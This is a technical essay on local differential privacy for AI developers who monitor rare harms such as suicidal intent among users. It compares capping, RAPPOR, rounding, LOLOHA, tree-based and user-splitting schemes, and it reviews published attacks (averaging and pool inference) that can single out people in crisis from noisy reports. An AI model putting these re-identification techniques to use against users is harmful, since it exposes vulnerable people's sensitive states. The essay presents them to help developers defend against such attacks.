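With a cap of 10,000, nobody's count is cut and the estimate is right on average, but its standard error is 9.6 million, which is more than the total itself. With a cap of 50, the estimate is about 8.0 million with a standard error of about 51,000. This is an excellent result for measuring how much ordinary people use the product, because it puts the average at about 8.0 messages per user, give or take 0.05. However, the scripts now count for only 5,000 messages in all, so the estimate leaves out nearly all of the million they sent.

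### Choosing the cap without seeing the data

The developer has to choose the cap without seeing the true counts. Raising it by one message recovers one more message from each user above the cap, but also increases the standard error by about 960 messages. As a rough rule, raising the cap is worthwhile only while more than about 960 of the million users are above it. In the example, only the 100 scripts have counts above 50, so there is no reason to raise the cap past 50.

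The number grows with √n. It is about 0.1% of users for a service with a million users, and about 29,000, or 0.003%, for one with 900 million. A larger service can therefore use a cap that truncates the values of a smaller share of its users.

The cap can be far higher when a trusted party adds the noise centrally. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (Joseph and Kulesza, 2026) gives a method for this case. For a single count per user, the method amounts to raising the cap until only about √(2/ρ) users exceed it, where ρ is another measure of privacy loss. The paper's tests use ρ = 0.1, which works out to four or five users. The two privacy measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between five users and 960 is much too large for that to explain.

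A simpler policy would cap values at a fixed percentile, such as the 99th. Joseph and Kulesza tried this on real data with central noise and found that the best percentile varies a lot between datasets. They point out that internet activity is especially likely to include a minority of users with values orders of magnitude above everyone else's, so the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles may be on completely different scales.

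Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Release of Data Streams under both Centralized and Local Differential Privacy*, came to the same conclusion about percentiles and built a method that also works with local noise. It takes four steps:

1. The first 65,536 values go towards choosing the cap. Each user randomizes their value with the Square Wave mechanism, which comes from *Estimating Numerical Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (2019) and is more likely to report numbers near the true one than numbers far from it.
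2. The server works out which distribution of true values would best explain the reports, using 1,024 possible values spread over the whole range.
3. For each possible cap, the server adds up two squared errors, one from the noise and one from the values that the cap would cut. It picks the cap with the smallest sum.
4. The server sends the cap to all the later users. Their software truncates each value, randomizes it and reports it.

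As the developer adds up more reports, the random noise in step 3 partly cancels out, but the truncation error does not, because truncation always pushes the total down. The formula therefore gives truncation more weight for totals over longer periods, and the best cap goes up.

The method chooses the cap with some values and estimates the total with others, so each value's ε covers only one of these steps. For a user who reports every day, these ε's still add up across values.

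The team tested the local version on four datasets: internet address lookups on a campus network, New York taxi fares, clicks on a Hungarian news site, and shop purchases. In the click data, 99.5% of values were 133 or lower, although the range went up to 41,270. A developer who set the cap at 41,270 to cover the full range would add 310 times as much noise as one who set it at 133.

The team compared their method with an unmodified Square Wave mechanism and with a baseline that always answers zero. They varied the ε for finding the cap from 0.2 to 2, and reported the values at ε = 1. Their method beat both alternatives on all four datasets. For the clicks and the purchases, it reduced the mean squared error by up to three orders of magnitude relative to the unmodified mechanism, which makes a typical error up to about 30 times smaller. For the lookups and the fares, the advantage was insignificant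 once ε reached 1.6. The results were somewhat unstable, and a larger ε for finding the cap didn't reliably improve them.

The paper's headline improvement of 6 to 10 orders of magnitude compares its central version with an earlier central method. It doesn't measure how well a developer can do with local noise.

Comparing a monitoring system with a baseline that always answers zero is a good test to borrow. If the system's error is larger than the quantity it is meant to measure, the developer would do better to assume that the quantity is zero. The cap of 10,000 in the example above fails this test.

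### What truncation does to abuse

For taxi fares, cutting off a few extreme values is harmless. In harm monitoring, those values may be what the developer is looking for.

Return to the 100 scripts, and suppose that the developer now counts only messages that a classifier has flagged. Ordinary users have none, and each script has 10,000 a day. The true total is 1 million, and this is what different caps do to the estimate at ε = 1:

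| Cap | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 960 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 96,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,600,000 |

The standard error is 9.6 times the estimate in every row, because raising the cap increases each script's contribution and the noise by the same factor. Dividing any row by its cap gives 100 users, give or take 960. So when all the abusers are at or above the cap, the developer's chance of noticing them depends only on how many there are, and would be no better if each sent a million messages a day.

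Truncation also removes any volume above the cap from each report. With a cap of 100, a user with 100 flagged messages and one with 10,000 both send a 1 with probability 73%, so no later analysis of their reports can tell them apart.

More generally, a count is no better than a yes-or-no question at detecting a rare harm. Each affected user adds at most M to the total, and users below the cap add less, while the noise is at least about 960 × M. If 1,000 users have three flagged messages each and the cap is 10, the estimated total is 3,000, give or take 9,600. Asking only whether each user had any flagged messages would give an estimate of 1,000, give or take 960. The developer should count messages only when it needs to know the volume itself and many users contribute to it.

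The method of Wang, Chen and colleagues, which adjusts the Square Wave mechanism for data with few large values, would make matters worse here. After estimating the distribution, the server finds the first five consecutive possible values that each have an estimated share below 0.01%, and sets everything above that point to zero. In the example, the possible values would be about ten messages apart, and no users fall between 50, where ordinary users stop, and 10,000. If the estimates in that gap come out low enough, the server deletes the scripts from the distribution before it chooses a cap. This would happen even if there were many more than 100 scripts, because the rule depends only on the gap below them.

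This is reasonable for the team's purpose, since most values beyond such a gap in noisy data are probably noise. But a developer shouldn't use one capped count for both product statistics and abuse monitoring, because under the rule above, the cap that gives the best estimate of ordinary use ignores up to about 960 extreme users in every million.

A developer who needs some idea of volume can replace the count with bands, for example 0, 1 to 9, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more flagged messages. With five categories, K-ary randomized response gives a standard error of about 1,390 users for each rare band at ε = 1. If 10,000 users were in the top band, the developer would see them clearly and know that together they sent at least 10 million flagged messages. If 100 users were in the top band, the estimate would be 100, give or take 1,390. Since each user in that band represents at least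 1,000 messages, that error corresponds to about 1.4 million messages, more than the scripts sent.

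## Reporting every day without using up the privacy budget

The error figures so far assume that each user sends one report. A developer who wants daily estimates needs daily reports, and the obvious approach is for the software to randomize each day's answer with fresh coin flips.

Suppose it does this at ε = 1 for a month, and a user's true answer is yes on all 30 days. The user will send about 22 yeses and 8 noes. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the user is a true case by e, or about 2.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. Together, the 30 reports multiply the odds by e^14, or about 1.2 million. If 0.15% of users are lasting cases like this, the chance that this user is one of them rises from 0.15% to 99.9%. Arcolezi and Palamidessi (2022), in *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy*, call this an averaging attack. The developer only has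 to add up one user's reports to carry it out.

The ε values of the reports add up, so the guarantee for the month is only ε = 30, and e^30 is about ten trillion. A rule that limits each day's ε but not the month's, like Apple's daily budgets, has the same problem.

Arcolezi and Palamidessi prove that no scheme can stay within a fixed privacy budget forever if every report has to reveal at least some fixed amount α about that day's answer. However small α is, the total exceeds any chosen budget ε after ε/α reports. Each remedy below therefore protects only part of a user's history, has each user report less often, or assumes that the true answer rarely changes.

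The simplest remedy is to split the budget evenly across the month, so the software uses ε = 1/30 each day and the total stays at ε = 1. With 100 million users, the daily estimate then has a standard error of 0.30 percentage points, or 300,000 people. If 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, as in OpenAI's weekly estimate, that would be 150,000 people, half the standard error.

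### What a month of reports should hide

Suppose a user's true answer is yes on days 10, 11 and 12 and no on the other 27 days. Three definitions of privacy over time differ in how much of this history they protect.

Event-level privacy covers one report. It applies the usual inequality to any two histories that differ on a single day, so at ε = 1 it hides whether the classifier flagged the user on day 11. It protects the three-day episode much less, because the three reports together can multiply the odds by e^3, or about 20. *DPI* (Feng, Mohammady and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of location data, where event-level privacy protects each place a person visits but not the route between them.

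Under w-event privacy, the two histories may differ on any days within a stretch of w consecutive days. With w = 7, it hides the whole episode, like any other that lasts a week or less. The guarantee is weaker for a user with one episode in the first week and another in the fourth.

User-level privacy covers any two histories. It hides whether the user had three bad days, thirty or none. For a collection that lasts exactly 30 days, it is the same as w-event privacy with w = 30. For one with no end date, it would take infinite noise, and *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) gives this as the reason for its poor long-term accuracy. (Feng and colleagues try to get around this with a series of ever-smaller budgets whose sum stays finite. Their system needs a trusted party that holds the true data, so it provides central privacy, not local.)

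For suicidal intent, event-level privacy seems too weak, since a crisis rarely lasts only one day. A developer should at least choose a w long enough to cover a typical episode, and should publish w along with ε.

### Storing the noise: RAPPOR

Google's RAPPOR system defeats the averaging attack by reusing its noise. As Arcolezi and Palamidessi describe it, the software randomizes in two steps:

1. In the permanent step, the software randomizes each true value once, the first time it occurs, and stores the result. Whenever the same value occurs again, it goes back to the stored answer. This reuse is called memoization.
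2. In the instantaneous step, it randomizes the stored answer again every day before sending it. In Google's deployment, a stored 1 went out as a 1 with probability 75%, and a stored 0 went out as a 1 with probability 25%.

If a user's true value never changes, a developer who averages a year of their reports can recover only the stored answer, which is already noisy. The second step makes it harder to recognize the stored answer and to tell which day it changes.

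The software stores one answer for each possible true value, and each stored answer uses up some of the budget. A yes-or-no question has two possible values, so the software can spend ε = 0.5 on each and keep the total at 1. With 100 million users and Google's settings for the second step, the standard error for one day is about 0.041 percentage points, one-seventh of the error from splitting the budget. Averaging the 30 daily estimates reduces it only to about 0.021, because the stored noise is the same every day.

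But that total of 1 is a guarantee only "on the users' values", as Arcolezi and Palamidessi put it. Their definition deliberately leaves out any information in the order of the reports. They point out that RAPPOR's long-term protection works only if the true value rarely or never changes, or changes in an uncorrelated way.

For a rare harm, the sensitive information is when a user's answer changes. Nearly everyone's usual answer is no, so if a user's stored answer changes after months of staying the same, the new true value is almost certainly yes. In the example, the stored answers for yes and no differ for about 53% of users, and only the daily noise hides their switch. The noise hides a short episode fairly well. If all three reports from the user in the example point towards a switch, they multiply the odds of an episode by about 17, from 0.15% to 2.5%. But if the crisis lasts a month,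 the reports will reveal it almost with certainty for those 53%.

RAPPOR therefore works well for facts about users that stay the same throughout the reporting period, such as which language they write in, but poorly for temporary ones, such as being in a crisis.

### Rounding before storing: Microsoft's method

Memoization works even less well for counts. If a user sends eight messages on Monday and nine on Tuesday, each count gets its own stored noisy answer. After a month of slightly different counts, the developer has many independent noisy answers about roughly the same number and can average out much of the noise.

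Microsoft Research solves this with α-point rounding, which it combines with the one-bit mean mechanism. Suppose the cap is 50 messages a day:

1. The developer chooses a coarse grid, in this case just the values 0 and 50.
2. Each device draws a secret random number α between 0 and 49 and keeps it for good.
3. Every day, the device adds α to the true count. If the sum reaches 50, it rounds the count up to 50, and otherwise down to 0. A device with α = 20 therefore rounds up on days with 30 or more messages.
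4. The device sends the bit that it stored for that grid value at the start.

Among users who send eight messages, 16% have an α large enough to round up to 50, and 16% of 50 is eight, so the average is correct. This rounding adds no error to a single day's estimate, because the one-bit mechanism would have turned a count of eight into a "yes" with probability 16% anyway. The device now makes that random choice once instead of every day. If a user's count varies between 5 and 12, the device sends the same bit all month unless the user's threshold lies between 6 and 12, which has a probability of 14%.

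The guarantee applies to users who share a behavior pattern, meaning that their rounded values change on the same days. If two such users each have j different rounded values, no sequence of reports is more than e^(jε) times as likely from one as from the other. With a grid of two values, j is at most 2, however long the collection lasts. The guarantee doesn't protect the pattern itself. Microsoft Research acknowledges that memoization violates differential privacy, because the developer can easily distinguish a user whose value keeps changing from one whose value is constant. If a user's bit changes between two days, the true count must have changed too. For app usage, this means the person must have used the app on at least one of the two days. If the device counts flagged messages instead, the classifier must have flagged at least one.

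To see how many users share a pattern, the team used records of 3 million people's daily use of two apps over 31 days. For each app, more than 2 million users had the same rounded value on all 31 days, so they were hidden in a very large crowd. But 1% to 5% of users, depending on the grid, shared their pattern with at most one other person. These users had complex, irregular behavior, and in harm monitoring they could easily include people who go in and out of crisis.

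One-bit reports were more accurate than Laplace noise, even with rounding and memoization included, in tests on the same data with ε from 0.1 to 10, 300,000 to 3 million users, and 3,000 runs of each method. Daily use was capped at 24 hours, so at ε = 1 with 3 million users, the error formulas give a standard error for average daily use of about 48 seconds with the one-bit method and 71 seconds with Laplace noise.

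The team added output perturbation, which flips each stored bit with some probability every time the device sends it, to make it harder to tell when a change happened. A flip probability of 1/10 raises the 48 seconds to about 63, and 1/3 raises it to about 160. In the tests, results at 1/10 were still comparable to those with Laplace noise, and the team called 1/3 tolerable when there were many users.

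Microsoft deployed the method in Windows 10 to measure how many seconds people spend in each app. Devices report every six hours with ε = 1 and a flip probability of 0.2. (Microsoft Research puts the ε of a single round at 0.686, but its own formula gives about 0.57 for these settings.) Each report can raise the odds that the stored bit has changed by a factor of up to four. A change that lasts one day affects four reports, which together can raise the odds by a factor of up to 256. So the flips can hide the exact hour of a change, but not that someone's behavior was different for several days.

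### Longer lists of harms, and LOLOHA

Memoization has another weakness when the true value is one of many categories. Suppose the software stores a row of 100 noisy bits for each of 100 categories. The rows will almost certainly all differ. If the developer learns a user's true category for one day, perhaps because the user wrote to customer support about it, the developer can recognize the row sent that day and identify every other day on which the user was in the same category.

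In Microsoft Research's solution, each device reports only a few randomly chosen bits of the row, and always the same ones. With a single bit, about half the categories share each possible response, so the developer can no longer tell which category a response represents. This reduces accuracy, because only a fraction of users report each bit. With ten categories and one bit per device, the error is about √10, or 3.2, times as large as with the full row.

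Arcolezi and Palamidessi tested how well this hides changes on four datasets, three of which they built from census data. When devices reported every bit, the server could detect every change for practically 100% of users. When they reported one bit, it could do so for at most 0.005%. But the second figure counts only users for whom the server detected every change, and people in these datasets changed many times over 80 to 260 rounds, so it understates the risk for people who change rarely. A user with one crisis has only two changes, at its start and end. With one stored bit for each state, the server detects both changes or neither, and at ε = 1 it detects both for about half of all users.

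Their own protocol, LOLOHA, uses hashing to shorten the list before storing anything:

1. Each device picks a random hashing rule with g groups, where g can be as small as two.
2. It randomizes its group number once for each group and stores the results.
3. Every day, it looks up the stored answer for the current group, randomizes it again and sends it.

With LOLOHA, the stored answers then use at most g times ε in total, while RAPPOR may use K times ε. For ten categories and a total budget of 1, each stored answer can use 0.1 with RAPPOR and 0.5 with LOLOHA with two groups. With 100 million users, the standard error for a rare category, before the daily noise, is about 0.20 percentage points with RAPPOR and 0.041 with LOLOHA. However, LOLOHA puts "none" and a given harm in the same group on about half of all devices, so a crisis doesn't change the stored answer on those devices.

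In the tests, a version of LOLOHA tuned for accuracy had about the same error as the best earlier protocol of the same kind. The two-group version used 15 to 25 times less of the privacy budget than the earlier protocols. The paper calls these figures "orders of magnitude", but they are multiples. Grouping doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, because there are already only two possible answers.

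LOLOHA also has a practical flaw, which the paper acknowledges. Each device permanently keeps the hashing rule it sends to the server, so the rule acts as a unique identifier. A relay that strips IP addresses would do little to stop the developer from linking a user's reports.

### Spending the budget only on changes

Most people's answer to a question about a rare harm is the same every day, so repeating it seems to waste privacy budget. A third family of protocols uses the budget to report changes in the answer instead.

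One of the first methods was THRESH, by Joseph, Roth, Ullman and Waggoner (2018). Arcolezi and Palamidessi explain that users first vote, with noise, on whether the last published estimate has become too inaccurate. The server collects new answers only if enough of them vote yes. This saves budget while the total is stable, but the votes use part of the budget, and the method requires an assumption about how many updates there will be. Also, if a harm rose from 0.05% to 0.10% of users, very few people would have any reason to vote yes.

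Erlingsson and colleagues (2019) limit the number of changes per user instead, and use a binary tree to add them up. A simple version for 32 days and a yes-or-no harm could work like this:

1. The developer allows each user at most two changes. A change is +1 on the day the harm starts and −1 on the day it stops.
2. The tree divides the month into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 days. Each device picks one block length at random, and also decides at random whether to report its first change or its second.
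3. At the end of every block of that length, the device sends +1 or −1. If the chosen change fell within the block, it sends a noisy version of the change. If not, it flips a fair coin.
4. For the number of people affected on day 13, the server adds the estimates for a block of eight days, a block of four and a block of one.

Only one of a device's reports depends on the user's data, and the coin flips hide which one, so the whole month uses a single ε of the privacy budget. For 100 million users and ε = 1, the standard error for a typical day is about 0.17 percentage points, a little over half the error from splitting the budget.

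The limit on changes is a form of truncation. A user who goes in and out of crisis five times has ten changes, and with a limit of two, the server receives no report of the other eight. Raising the limit adds noise to every user's reports. According to Arcolezi and Palamidessi, the error of such protocols grows in proportion to the number of changes allowed, or more slowly in the better ones. These protocols work best when a harm starts at most once per user and then lasts.

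### Dividing the users instead of the budget

The last remedy is to have each user report on only one day of the month, using the full privacy budget. This is the simplest remedy and probably the best for most harm monitoring.

*LDP-IDS* (Ren, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that splitting the users always gives a smaller error than splitting the budget when the devices use K-ary randomized response. When ε is small, the standard error of a prevalence is about 1/(ε√n). Splitting the budget over 30 days divides ε by 30, which makes the error 30 times larger. Splitting the users into 30 groups divides n by 30, so the error grows only by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. For 100 million users and a total ε of 1, each day's group has 3.3 million people, and the standard error is 0.053 percentage points, compared with 0.30 when the budget is split.

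The advantage gets larger as the protected period gets longer:

| What ε = 1 covers | Daily error, splitting the budget | Daily error, dividing the users |
|---|---|---|
| Any one day | 0.010 points | 0.010 points |
| Any 7 consecutive days | 0.070 points | 0.025 points |
| Any 30 consecutive days | 0.30 points | 0.053 points |

It also beats the binary tree, whose daily error was three times as large. The tree's error grows only slowly with the length of the collection, so the tree eventually becomes more accurate. With these numbers, that takes about three years and happens only if nobody changes more than twice in that time.

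A device's silence on 29 days out of 30 reveals nothing, because the schedule doesn't depend on the user's behavior. The schedule therefore doesn't break the rule that devices should report even when nothing has happened. If the collection continues after the first month, each user must keep to a 30-day cycle. With a new random day each month, someone might report on day 28 and again on day 33, which would use up ε = 2 within a week. Even with a fixed cycle, the guarantee covers only 30 days at a time, and a user's total over a year is about ε = 12.

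Ren and colleagues also let the data determine when to make a new estimate. The server uses reports from half of each day's users to estimate the change since the last published figure. It collects reports from the other half only if that change is larger than the expected error of a new estimate. In one version, called population absorption, users who weren't needed on quiet days become available for the next estimate. After nine quiet days, an estimate on the tenth can draw on 16.7 million users and reach a standard error of about 0.024 points.

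This has two drawbacks for harm monitoring. The daily test uses only 1.7 million people and has a standard error of 0.074 points, so a harm on the scale of OpenAI's 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania could double without the test detecting it. And after an estimate that absorbs nine days' worth of extra users, the server has to repeat that estimate for the next nine days. If a faulty model is released on the first of those days, the published number won't change for more than a week.

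The team compared seven methods on three artificial datasets, each with 200,000 users and 800 time steps, and on three real ones: the positions of 10,357 Beijing taxis, check-ins by 265,149 Foursquare users in 77 countries, and clicks on advertisements in 117 categories by about a million Taobao customers. Methods that divided the users had much smaller relative errors than those that split the budget. For the artificial data, at ε = 1 and w = 30, the formulas give a standard error of 6.7 percentage points for splitting the budget evenly and 1.2 for dividing the users evenly. The true share in one of these datasets moved between 2.5% and 12.5%, so only dividing the users could have tracked it. Neither method would have found a harm that affects 0.15% of users.

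Dividing the users also meant far fewer reports. With w = 20, each user sent an average of 0.04 to 0.05 reports per time step, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 when the server split the budget.

One of the seven methods asked everyone on the same day, then repeated the answer until the window ended. It sometimes had the smallest average error because most of the data changed slowly. But in tests at ε = 1 and w = 50, it was generally the worst at spotting unusually high values. A developer who chose a method by its average error could easily pick the one that is worst at detecting a sudden harm.

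In the most recent extension, *PLDP-IDS* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each user chooses a personal window and a personal ε, so the server no longer has to give everyone the protection that the most cautious user wants. The paper gives the example of 10,000 drivers in five regions, 200 of whom want protection over eight time steps while the rest want four. With a split budget, protecting everyone over eight steps leads to a standard error of 15.3 percentage points, and following each driver's choice reduces it to 7.5.

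The best version of the scheme had a mean squared error 52% lower than a direct extension of Ren and colleagues' method on two real datasets, and 41% lower on three artificial ones. This means the typical error was about 31% lower on the real datasets and 23% lower on the artificial ones.

People in distress may well choose the strictest settings, and the groups would then differ in what the developer wants to measure. Du and colleagues simulated this with 120,000 users in four groups. Their basic method gives more weight to the groups with less noise, and its mean squared error rose 23-fold as the groups became more different. A version that estimated each group separately and weighted it by its size kept about the same error, so it is the safer choice for monitoring harm. The scheme also treats each user's settings as public, so somebody who switches to the strictest level during a crisis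 reveals something by switching.

In this scheme, each device records when it has reported and refuses any request that would exceed its privacy budget, which is a feature worth copying in any system. A refusal reveals nothing about the data because it depends only on the dates of earlier reports. A dishonest server can distort the estimates, but it can't weaken the privacy guarantee.

### Brief bursts and lasting harms

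Here is how the methods compare for a yes-or-no question with 100 million users, 30 days and a total of ε = 1. Errors are in percentage points, and 0.01 points is 10,000 people.

| Method | What the total covers | Error for one day | Error for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the budget | Everything | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| Binary tree, two changes per user | Everything | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| RAPPOR | The answers, not their timing | 0.041 | 0.021 |
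| One random day per user | Everything | 0.053 | 0.0096 |
| One survey at the end | Everything | No daily figure | 0.0096 |

In the first four rows, the monthly figure is the average of the daily estimates. The survey in the last row asks each user once whether the harm occurred on any day of the month.

Suppose a harm affects the same 150,000 people on all 30 days. If each user reports on one randomly chosen day, the daily estimates are rough, at 150,000 give or take 53,000, but their average is 150,000 give or take 9,600. The developer gets a daily series as well as the precision of a single large survey, so there is little reason to use another method for lasting harms.

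Suppose a faulty update affects 150,000 people on a single day before the developer withdraws it. The estimate for that day is again 150,000, give or take 53,000, which is weak evidence at best because noise could produce a peak on any of the 29 other days. In the monthly average, the burst shrinks to 5,000 people, give or take 9,600, and can't be distinguished from noise. The survey at the end of the month would detect it easily, at 150,000, give or take 9,600, but would not show when it happened.

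A compromise between the two is to have each user still report on one random day, but report whether the harm occurred at any time in the last seven days. Seven daily groups then have a chance to report the burst, and averaging their estimates gives 150,000 with a standard error of about 20,000. The daily series rises on the day of the update and falls a week later, which gives a rough date. Looking back uses no extra privacy budget within the month, because ε limits what the report reveals, however many days it summarizes. If the collection continues, users have to report every 36 days instead of every 30, so that no 30-day stretch of their history can affect two reports.

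The classifier's false flags limit how far back a report can look, because they accumulate over days as they do over messages. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless user in 1,000 each day, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 700,000 of the 100 million users over a week and 3 million over a month, compared with 150,000 true cases. A 10% error in the assumed false positive rate would shift the weekly estimate by 70,000 and the monthly one by 300,000, far more than the privacy noise would. With a second classifier that removes 99% of the false flags, the same error would shift the estimates by only about 700 and 3,000. A developer who wants to catch brief harms should therefore improve the classifier before lengthening the period each report covers.

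## Checking what the reports still reveal about a person

A schedule with a total of ε = 1 a month sounds cautious, but the number tells a user nothing until somebody turns it into a probability. Bayes' rule does this:

odds after a report = odds before it × (chance of that report from a true case ÷ chance of it from anyone else).

Local differential privacy limits the ratio in brackets to e^ε, and a "yes" in yes-or-no randomized response reaches that limit. If an attacker knows only that 0.15% of all users show the harm, a "yes" at ε = 1 therefore raises their estimate of the probability that this user shows it to no more than 0.41%.

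Some attackers know more. An insurer who has heard that the user was recently in hospital might start from 10%.

| ε | False answers | Probability after a "yes", starting from 0.15% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.41% | 23% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.1% | 45% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 82% | 99.7% |

ε limits how far one report can move the attacker's estimate, so somebody who already suspects the user ends up much closer to certainty.

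At ε = 8, the software gives a false answer about once in 3,000 reports. Among a million users with 1,500 true cases, about 1,830 reports are "yes", and about 1,500 of those come from true cases. Whoever obtains the reports has a fairly good list of people in crisis, although the formal guarantee still holds.

According to 9to5Mac, Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, thinks that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee". He gave Wired the example of a phone that uploads its owner's medical condition every day at ε = 14. After one upload, the company's analysts could be 50% certain that the person had the condition, and after two they would be virtually sure. These figures fit a condition that affects about one person in a million, because one report at ε = 14 can multiply the odds by e^14, or about 1.2 million. For a harm that affects 0.15%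 of users, a single "yes" at ε = 14 would make the analysts 99.9% certain that the user was affected.

### Reading the budget out of the code

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use local differential privacy, but didn't publish its ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the value from the software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). They decompiled the code, traced it with a debugger, read its configuration files and database, and changed settings to see what happened.

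Each emoji record had ε = 1 and each new-word record ε = 2. Every 18 hours, the computer selected some of the stored records for a report to Apple. Every day, it topped up a separate allowance for each type of data. For the four features Apple announced first, these allowances came to ε = 16 a day. One of the four didn't seem to work on macOS yet, so the practical maximum there was 6 a day. On iOS 10.1.1, it was 14. At 6 a day, the total reaches 180 in a month and 2,190 in a year, and the system set no limit on it.

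Unused allowance also carried over. In one of the team's examples, a user types no emoji for 20 days, then types two in each of ten keyboard languages. The allowance normally grows by only one emoji record a day, but the computer sends ten records that day and the other ten the next. This rule would be particularly bad for harm monitoring, because a user who had been fine for months would have a large allowance saved up, and the software could use it all during the first crisis.

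The limits also changed between versions. From macOS 10.12.1 to 10.12.3, Apple doubled the daily allowance for new words from one record to two. In a test version of iOS 11, the permitted daily privacy loss was at least 29 higher than before. Tang and colleagues praised some of Apple's safeguards, such as excluding records from the reports if their ε exceeded a fixed maximum. They objected that users couldn't find out their total privacy loss without reverse-engineering the software, and asked Apple to publish the code and let users adjust the rate of loss.

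They may even have underestimated the privacy loss for new words. The software flipped each bit of such a record with probability 1/(e² + 1), which they counted as ε = 2. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* later described encoding a word as a row of bits with a single 1. The same flip rate then gives ε = 4, because the rows for two different words differ in two places. If macOS 10.12 already encoded words this way, each record revealed up to twice as much as its setting suggested. An auditor therefore has to check what the noise is applied to as well as the number in the settings file.

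Apple rejected the team's figures. It told Wired that it adds different amounts of noise to different types of data, and that users had far more protection than the researchers acknowledged.

### Guessing a habit from noisy reports

Adding up ε gives a limit on what an attacker could learn in the worst case. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) tested what an attacker could learn in practice from Apple's Count Mean Sketch, the scheme behind its emoji statistics.

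For each report, the device picks one of 65,536 hashing rules, each of which assigns every emoji to one of 1,024 positions. It makes a row of bits with a 1 at the position of the emoji the user typed, then flips each bit with probability 12% (at ε = 4). The resulting row contains about 120 false 1s, so a single report reveals very little about which emoji the user typed.

The attack goes after a habit instead, such as the skin tone that a user normally chooses:

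1. The attacker sorts emoji into pools, in this case one for each of six skin tones.
2. For each report, the attacker calculates how likely that row of bits would be if the user favored a given pool. Popular emoji get more weight.
3. The attacker combines these likelihoods over all of the user's reports, allowing for different habits. Some users rarely choose emoji with a skin tone, and some switch between tones.
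4. The attacker names the most likely pool and calculates how confident to be in the answer.

The team ran this attack on 150,000 simulated users, where a random guess would be right 17% of the time. With one report a day, the attacker guessed correctly for 29% of users after a week and 64% after six months. The confidence scores were accurate, so an attacker could pick out the easiest targets. After 90 reports, the attacker made no mistakes about the 5% of users with the highest scores. These users often chose emoji with a skin tone and nearly always chose the same tone.

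An attacker who didn't know which emoji were popular did much worse, with 31% after six months. But Apple collects the reports to find out which emoji are popular, so it would have this information.

The simulation included many users with strong habits, and the team didn't try to measure how many real people are vulnerable. They did repeat the test with the emoji of about 18,000 Twitter users. The attacker was right about more than half of them after only seven reports. For the fifth of users with the highest confidence scores, accuracy was 61% after seven reports and 82.5% after 180. (If one tone is much more common than the others on Twitter, an attacker who always named it would also do better than 17%, so the advantage over guessing may be smaller than it looks.)

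A second test used visits to 60 news websites in five political groups, from left to right. The score below is the attacker's accuracy, averaged over looser and stricter confidence cut-offs, and random guessing gives 0.20:

| Reports per user | ε = 0.1 per report | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
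| 90 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 180 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Gadotti and colleagues treated ε = 8 as Apple's setting for websites. At that level, three months of noisy reports were almost as revealing as the true visits. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives ε = 4 for its website features, with up to two reports a day. The attack is weaker at ε = 4, but at two reports a day, collecting 90 reports would take 45 days instead of three months.

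In the column for ε = 0.1, the attack learned nothing, even though the total after 180 reports is 18, which is almost worthless as a guarantee. With yes-or-no reports, for example, a user whose true answer is always yes sends about 94.5 yeses and 85.5 noes. Most of these cancel out, so together they multiply the odds that the true answer is yes by about e^0.9, or 2.5, although the guarantee allows a factor of 66 million. A large total made up of many tiny losses may therefore be fairly harmless, while the same total from a few reports at ε = 4 or 8 is not.

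Reducing ε makes the totals less accurate, though. With 100 million reports, the average error in a website's estimated popularity was about 19% at ε = 8 and 175% at ε = 1, even leaving out the least popular fifth of sites.

The same kind of attack works on a harm flag. Suppose each device reports a yes-or-no flag for suicidal intent every day at ε = 4, Apple's setting for emoji, and the classifier makes no mistakes. In one month, 1,500 of a million users show suicidal intent on six days each, and the rest never do. The rest send a false "yes" on only 1.8% of days, so they very rarely send six in a month. If the developer picks out every user with six or more yeses, it catches about 1,400 of the 1,500 and wrongly includes about 14 other people.

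### Apple's defense, and what it changed

Both attacks require knowing which reports came from the same person. Apple doesn't put device identifiers in its reports, and it says a restricted server immediately discards IP addresses and any association between records. In its overview, Apple concedes that many observations of one user could in theory reveal that user's activity, and cites the missing identifiers and the limits on daily reports as safeguards.

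If Apple does all this, the attack fails, because a user's reports can't be linked to each other. The researchers object that users have to trust Apple to do it. *Privacy gaps in Apple’s data collection scheme revealed*, by Brogan, quotes Gadotti as saying that relying on trust defeats the purpose of local differential privacy. The team argues that if users could trust Apple to remove identifiers, the noise would be mostly unnecessary.

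That goes slightly too far, since the noise would still help if somebody intercepted a report before Apple removed the address. But a company that has discarded identifiers for years could start keeping them at any time without changing anything on the user's device, so users shouldn't count deletion on the server as part of the guarantee.

Apple also argued that hashing gives users extra deniability because many websites share each position in the row. This does make it harder to tell which website a single report refers to, but the effect averages out over many reports. When the team removed the hashing from the website test, the attacker's scores hardly changed.

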